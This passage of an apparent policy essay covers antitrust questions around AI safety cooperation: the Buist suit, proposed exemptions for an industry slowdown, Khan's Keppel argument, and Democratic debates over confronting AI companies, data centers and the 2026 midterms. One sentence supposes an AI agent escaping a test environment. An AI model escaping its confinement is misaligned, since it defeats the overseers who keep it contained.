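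The plaintiffs will struggle to prove an agreement. Executives can praise a proposal without committing to it, and the suit came six days after the essay, too soon to show that any product had suffered. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, though the companies could have spent those weeks on safety tests and never discussed speed. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That is a sensible concession, since American law generally lets competitors lobby together.

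### Two very different exemptions

Congress was already considering a smaller exemption when Amodei published his essay. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption at one stage of the year's defense policy negotiations. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

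Sharing information about threats leaves each company free to decide what to build and when to release it. If OpenAI told Google how an agent had escaped from a test environment, Google could fix the same weakness and keep to its schedule. Customers would lose nothing unless the companies also exchanged release dates or training plans. Congress has set a precedent by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks.

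An exemption for slowing down would let competitors jointly decide how quickly customers get better products. Amodei asked only for permission to talk, but he intended the talks to lead to limits on progress. The companies' requests seem to have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

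### The anti-monopoly objection

Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic FTC commissioner under Khan, responded the day after Amodei's essay appeared. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes his warning about "a cartel of billionaire AI companies." Bedoya called the talk of human extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" and said the companies had a commercial motive, given the economics of their industry and the threat from open models.

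The companies could plausibly want a truce to save money, since they are all spending enormous sums to keep up with one another. But Bedoya's point about open models is also a reason to doubt that a truce alone would work as a cartel. If four American companies slowed down by themselves, some of their customers would move to Meta or to free Chinese models, and a cartel that leaves out its cheapest competitors tends to fail. The companies would therefore profit most from an antitrust exemption that came with restrictions on open-weight models, so that combination would be more worrying than an exemption alone.

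Bedoya could accept that the danger is real and still make his argument, because competitors can take advantage of a real hazard as easily as an imaginary one. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A pact that held every company to the same rate of progress would help preserve its lead.

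Hanley and Rao (2026), who have both worked for the Open Markets Institute, called the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They proposed their own structure for safety talks, to be used until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their position therefore leaves room for companies to cooperate on safety if the companies don't write the terms themselves.

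Trump's officials also oppose the exemption. They called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because a company that expected regulation to take years might want an agreement in the meantime. The officials share the progressives' suspicion of the companies, but Trump has preferred to let the industry police itself, which Khan thinks is a serious mistake.

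### Khan's argument from a candy case

Khan answered Amodei that government already has the power to act. On September 13 she wrote that law enforcers can charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or untested products. She added that the FTC Act's ban on "unfair methods of competition" could apply to a developer that does something dangerous knowing it may force rivals to follow. For this she relied on *FTC v. Keppel*, a 1934 Supreme Court case.

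R. F. Keppel & Brother made penny candy for children. In one of its assortments, a few pieces had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so that a lucky child got the candy for free. The packages sold well in shops near schools, and manufacturers who thought it wrong to teach children to gamble lost business. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the order even though the practice did not fit the usual definition of an antitrust violation. The Court found it enough that Keppel had made its competitors choose between losing sales and doing something they had strong moral reasons to avoid.

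This resembles a race to cut corners on AI safety, and it suggests a way to end such a race without an agreement among the companies. The FTC's order against Keppel relieved the pressure on the other candy makers without letting them make a deal with each other.

*Keppel* would be much harder to apply to the speed of AI development, because "progress that is too fast" is not as easy to define and ban as a hidden penny. The FTC would do better to pick a specific practice, such as releasing a model without testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks. It would also need to show that more careful companies were losing business. Amodei has written that Anthropic sometimes gave up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles, and internal records might support his claim.

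Judges may resist too. In the early 1980s, appeals courts rejected several FTC attempts to stop conduct that ordinary antitrust law allowed. Khan's FTC adopted a broad reading of its powers in 2022, but courts need not accept it. Most product liability cases begin after someone has been hurt, which is too late for the catastrophes Amodei fears.

Khan's argument also depends on officials she doesn't trust, because only the FTC can enforce the part of the law that *Keppel* interpreted. In the autumn, the agency confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that on October 4 Khan advised people to take the news "with a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair had said that Trump alone decides what it does.

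### Guidance without an exemption

Felstead worries that AI companies don't cooperate because their lawyers advise against it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he lists several kinds of cooperation short of a pause, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and sharing computing power for safety research. He argues that even a groundless fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. He would like the antitrust agencies to issue guidance or Congress to grant narrow protection, but he rejects a general exemption for AI companies.

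It is hard to tell how much cooperation the law has prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an arrangement for sharing safety information. The lawyer Evan Miller (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*) thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. Felstead's concern is most convincing for an agreed pause, where the legal risk is greatest. *Buist* strengthens that concern, since the plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for legal permission as evidence against his company.

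Khan is partly responsible for the uncertainty. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, while she was chair. The agencies have since asked the public whether to issue new ones.

Most antitrust experts seem to favor that approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey the business lobby published in November, found that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute if the technology changes.

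Guidance would help with joint testing and accident reports, which are probably legal anyway. It would help much less with an agreement to slow down, because a letter from the Justice Department does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, who could have sued despite it.

### Would public rules settle the matter?

On September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "self-policing" and, when a reporter asked whether it was binding, said it was "morally" binding. Khan replied that social media companies had made similar promises a decade earlier, with bad results. The accord has since gained some substance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end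 of the year. But these are still promises, and a company under competitive pressure could abandon them.

Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railroads, drugs and nuclear power. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring. Amodei has moved in the same direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. The remaining dispute with Amodei is largely about what companies may agree on before Congress acts and how strict the law should be.

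In the earlier example, a penalty of 4 for racing would be enough to make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. A company that raced while its rival slowed down would get 6 instead of 10, less than the 7 it would get by slowing down too. If its rival raced, it would get 1 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Neither company would need to trust the other or agree on anything, and they could still compete on price and quality.

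Customers would still wait longer for better products, but elected officials would have made that choice. The companies would try to influence those officials. Expensive requirements could also keep out smaller competitors, though Congress could reduce that problem by applying the strictest rules only to developers of the most powerful models. Regulators would have to measure progress inside companies that know far more about their systems than any outsider. The progressives' other policies might add to this work, since breaking up the giants and helping startups would create more developers to supervise.

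American rules would not bind foreign developers. Felstead notes that Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop and to verify that the others had stopped. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favors talks with China alongside continued limits on its access to chips, and he welcomed a new hotline through which the American and Chinese governments can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline does not let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

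## Why should Democrats confront AI companies rather than court them?

Khan wants Congress to write rules for AI. Warren doubts that Democrats will write strong ones while trying to please wealthy donors, and she thinks voters will trust the party only if they see it take on powerful companies. Democrats who disagree with her want to work with the industry to build things people need, and they expect the party to lose money, jobs and elections if it is hostile to the industry.

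### Warren's case to the party

Warren (2026) rejected the view that Democrats lost in 2024 because they were too progressive in a January 12 speech at the National Press Club, *Elizabeth Warren’s Plan for a Revived Democratic Party*. She said the party had to choose between regaining working people's trust and softening its economic program for rich donors. She did not tell Democrats to stop raising money, and had just given more than $400,000 to state parties herself. She mentioned AI only briefly, mainly as an industry that tries to crush its political opponents.

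Warren's main example was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who gave $7 million to support Kamala Harris in 2024 and publicly pressed her to replace Khan. Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board and sat on OpenAI's until 2023, so he had an interest in what the FTC did. Warren defended Khan and other Biden-era enforcers as the first in decades to hold companies accountable for raising prices. She said Democrats could not rebuild trust by "excommunicating" those enforcers.

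Warren claimed that confrontation wins votes, that donations distort policy, and that her policies are right on their merits. Each claim could be true even if the others were false.

As electoral evidence, Warren cited a survey by the Democratic pollster Geoff Garin in which a populist message did better than one based on "abundance," the view that Democrats should remove obstacles to building and innovation. Such surveys test reactions to a message before opponents have answered it. She also pointed to Zohran Mamdani in New York and Mikie Sherrill, who won the New Jersey governorship by 14 points after promising to freeze utility rates. But she acknowledged that Democrats from every wing of the party had done well in 2025 by campaigning on the cost of living.

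Her evidence on donations is suggestive. Harris promised neither to fire Khan nor to keep her, and she narrowed a plan against price gouging after business allies objected. A better test came in 2022, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. A Senate committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 votes to 6. The bill would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products, but it never reached a full Senate vote. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it, but some Democrats also feared that it would make harmful content harder to remove.

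In making the policy case for confrontation, Warren cited the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which she said had returned more than a billion dollars a year to people who had been cheated. This is evidence that a tough regulator can work, but it has little bearing on whether cloud companies should own AI models.

### What confrontation means for AI

Most of Warren's AI proposals in 2026 concern finance, taxes or oversight. In April she warned of a crash like that of 2008. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026) gives her reasoning: AI companies are borrowing from private credit funds, which borrow from banks, so a failure could spread to people who never invested in AI. She proposed five safeguards:

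- limits on risky lending;
- a digital regulator to enforce antitrust, consumer protection and privacy law;
- higher taxes on Big Tech;
- more chip manufacturing in the United States;
- accountability for those who cause a crash, with no bailouts that leave families paying.

Only the regulator deals directly with monopoly.

Warren said the industry earned $20 billion in 2025 and would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending. Revenue has since grown quickly. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion by July. Reaching $2 trillion would still take a twentyfold increase, and the industry's debts will come due whether or not that happens. Warren and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would require a federal research office to collect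 data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). The proposal is modest and makes sense even if there is no bubble.

Fear of an AI bubble is compatible with fear of a monopoly, even though a technology that disappoints its investors is less worth monopolizing. In a crash, the companies with the most cash could buy the failed ones cheaply. American railroads overbuilt in the nineteenth century, and after many went bankrupt, a few financial groups gained control of them.

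In a May op-ed reproduced in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren for TIME* (2026), Warren called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, a wealth tax, and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. The money would fund health care, education and a jobs guarantee. She named no rate for the energy tax. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data center running all year would pay about $88 million, and a hundred of them would pay $8.8 billion. That would cover little of the cost of universal health care, so her plan depends mostly on the other taxes.

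An energy tax would give cloud companies a reason to make AI models more efficient, and Khan doubts they have one now. But they could pass the cost on to startups that rent their computers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports a different idea from Bernie Sanders, a public fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies. The fund could raise far more than the tax, but the government would then profit from any monopoly those companies held and might lose money by breaking one up.

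In July Warren accused AI companies of using trade talks to escape oversight. The Express Tribune's *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada requires companies to disclose details of their AI models only during a government investigation. Warren wanted regulators to have access without an investigation. An industry group that represents Google and Meta had described forced disclosure of source code and model weights as a threat to trade. The companies are right to worry about theft, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it, but this is a stronger reason to withhold weights from regulators than to withhold information about how a company tests its models.

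Warren's October letter to Anthropic concerned both finance and safety. The company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) had mentioned "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models, how the offering would affect the risks, and how much revenue growth came from customers with no financial ties to the company. The last question tests for the circular spending that FTC staff had described.

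In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Matt Scherer (2026) of the Open Markets Institute pointed to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and warned that workers and retirees would bear the losses. He is right that the commitments are large, but the public learned of them from the filing Anthropic had to make for its IPO. Blocking the sale would have protected small investors but left everyone else with less information. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, but that is weak evidence about whether Anthropic can make payments that stretch into the 2030s.

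Warren does not oppose AI companies on everything. She and Senator Andy Kim objected when the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use emergency production powers against Anthropic over the limits the company places on its models (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*).

### The allies' advice

In April 2026 the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project each published advice for a future Democratic House. Open Markets' *A Democratic House Majority Cannot Afford to Ignore Corporate Power* (Woolheater, 2026) put AI near the center of its advice. Woolheater wanted Democrats to protect states' right to regulate AI, hold aggressive hearings, and pass the 2022 platform bill along with the AMERICA Act, which would break up the largest online advertising businesses. She thought such laws would also shape how companies distribute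 AI.

*To Guard Democracy Democrats Need to Break Up the Monopolies* (Hegde, 2026) set out the American Economic Liberties Project's program and did not mention AI. Hegde wanted Congress to investigate merger settlements that lobbyists had arranged with Trump's officials, then break up monopolies in medicine, meatpacking and technology. She thought Judge Mehta had been too lenient with Google and that Congress should start from the remedies the Justice Department had sought.

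The American Economic Liberties Project works on AI mostly in the states. Its November 2025 brief describes how Google, Meta and Amazon use nondisclosure agreements to keep local officials from revealing who is behind a proposed data center (American Economic Liberties Project, 2025). In *New Brief Offers Roadmap for States to Fight Back*, Pat Garofalo, who directs the group's state and local work, complained that some projects receive subsidies worth many times a county's annual budget. Ending the secrecy should be the least controversial part of this agenda, since a town can't judge whether a data center is worth having unless it knows the terms.

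The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project both oppose federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. When House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, the institute's *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* called it "a democracy-free decade". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the American Economic Liberties Project replied that an order could not cancel laws already in force.

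Some Democrats were more willing to compromise. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favors free enterprise, reported in June that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a Republican had released a draft law that would preempt state rules. By December she had her own bill, which would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The allies also disagree about which danger matters most. Scherer titled one essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. Warren has asked about both dangers. If Democrats followed Scherer, they would prioritize bank exposure and accounting, and a company could satisfy them on those issues while releasing a dangerous model.

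### The case for building with the industry

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made the best-known case for the other side in their 2025 book *Abundance*. They argue that many of America's shortages result from choices, many of them made by liberals. Since the 1970s, Democratic states and cities have added reviews, zoning rules and contracting requirements that each had a purpose but together make it very hard to build. California voters approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008 and still have no trains. When a section of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro suspended the usual procedures, and union crews reopened the road in 12 days.

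Klein and Thompson also make an electoral argument. High housing costs are pushing people out of Democratic states, which then lose seats in Congress and electoral votes. If the trend continues, then after the 2030 census a Democrat could carry every state Harris won, add Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and still lose the presidency. On this view, a party has to deliver homes and cheap energy to win trust, and can't just name villains instead.

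On AI, this argument means letting the companies build while asking for something in return. Shapiro welcomed Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania, which promised at least 1,250 permanent jobs. That is few jobs for the money, but a hostile state might have lost the investment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and a year later signed a narrower one that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom's approach produced a law while Congress passed nothing comparable, although the industry had helped defeat the stricter bill.

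Hoffman's argument is more openly about money and allies. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2026), he thinks Democrats alienated Silicon Valley by attacking cryptocurrency and regulating heavily. He responded to Warren's speech by saying her politics "shrinks the tent." Democrats had some reason to worry, since the crypto industry's main campaign group spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. But Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so the money may not have decided the race.

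Warren replied to the abundance movement that bad rules often survive because companies profit from them. She had won a law to make hearing aids cheaper by overriding state regulations, and manufacturers then fought to keep those regulations. This example supports both sides, because the rules were a real obstacle and an industry was defending them. Warren said she supported making government more effective, but objected that wealthy donors were using abundance to make the party friendlier to big business. That may be true of some donors, but it doesn't answer Klein and Thompson's account of the railway.

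For AI, the dispute matters most when it concerns data centers. Warren wrote that electricity costs near large data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. Her figure appears to come from a 2025 Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices in the worst-affected places, and wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. The National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers Taxpayers Can Be Victors Not Victims in the AI Revolution* cites an analysis showing that the ten states with the most data centers paid an average of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against 14.39 cents elsewhere. But statewide averages can hide local increases, and the same analysis found that prices grew slightly faster in the data center states over a decade.

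An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the same cost is spread over more use and everyone pays 8 cents. If the utility must spend another $500 million a year on new equipment and charges all customers alike, everyone pays 12 cents. A Democrat from either camp could support making the data center pay for that equipment itself, which would keep the other customers' rate at 8 cents.

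The camps overlap elsewhere too. Lowman (2026), in *Weekly Rewind*, a newsletter on the fight against corporate power, praises Warren's housing bill for cutting anticompetitive regulations and increasing supply, which is what abundance advocates want. The Liberal Patriot, a center-left publication, argued early in Trump's second term that antitrust had historically helped spread investment to neglected regions. It also warned that the many antitrust proposals made "an unwieldy pitch" and that few voters missed the Biden years.

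### Polls, money and the midterms

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* reports that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities.

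People can hold all of these views without caring how many companies sell cloud computing. Some might dislike the effects of antitrust, since more competition could make AI develop faster. The AP-NORC majorities also included both parties, so Republicans can campaign on the same fears. The polls show that regulating AI would be popular, but they are weak evidence for Warren's particular program.

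The industry's largest campaign group, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group prefers one national standard to separate state laws. It set up one affiliate to support Democrats and another for Republicans. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards.

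Several Democrats made data centers a campaign issue. According to The Contrarian, James Talarico proposed ending Texas's tax breaks for them, and Brown, running again in Ohio, called his opponent the "face of data centers". Abdul El-Sayed, the Senate nominee in Michigan, supported a moratorium on new data centers until federal protections were in place.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

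The results support Warren's view that Democrats can win without the AI industry's approval, but they do not show that confronting it gained many votes, because almost any message would have appeared to work in such a good year for the party. The choice between confronting companies and courting them is also less clear-cut than she presents it, since a Democrat who wanted strict AI rules could have had help from a group that Anthropic funded. Warren might reasonably ask what Anthropic will expect in return, especially as the company has been promoting its own AI bill in Congress.

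### What Warren and her allies can do in 2027

Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and would normally become its chair in January. The committee oversees banks, securities markets and export controls, so as chair she would have the most direct power over AI debt, future IPOs and chip sales. Other committees handle antitrust and taxes, and tax bills must begin in the House.

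Chips may offer the best chance of a new law. In June Warren was working with Republicans on three bills, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). They would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, restrict the equipment for making them, and track smuggled ones. As chair, she could schedule the committee's votes on them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, refused her invitation to testify at that hearing, but a committee with a Democratic majority could issue subpoenas.

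Most other bills will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The main proposals on advanced AI would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would not break up any company. Stopping federal preemption is easier, because either house can do it by refusing to pass a bill. State legislators introduced more than 300 data center bills in 41 states in 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, so preserving states' power to legislate could have large effects.

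Congress can hold hearings without the president's approval. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with subpoenas as well as hearings. Woolheater's model is the House investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google that David Cicilline led during Trump's first term. Lina Khan was one of the lawyers who worked on it. The investigation's proposals for breaking up the companies never became law, but it put their internal documents on the public record.
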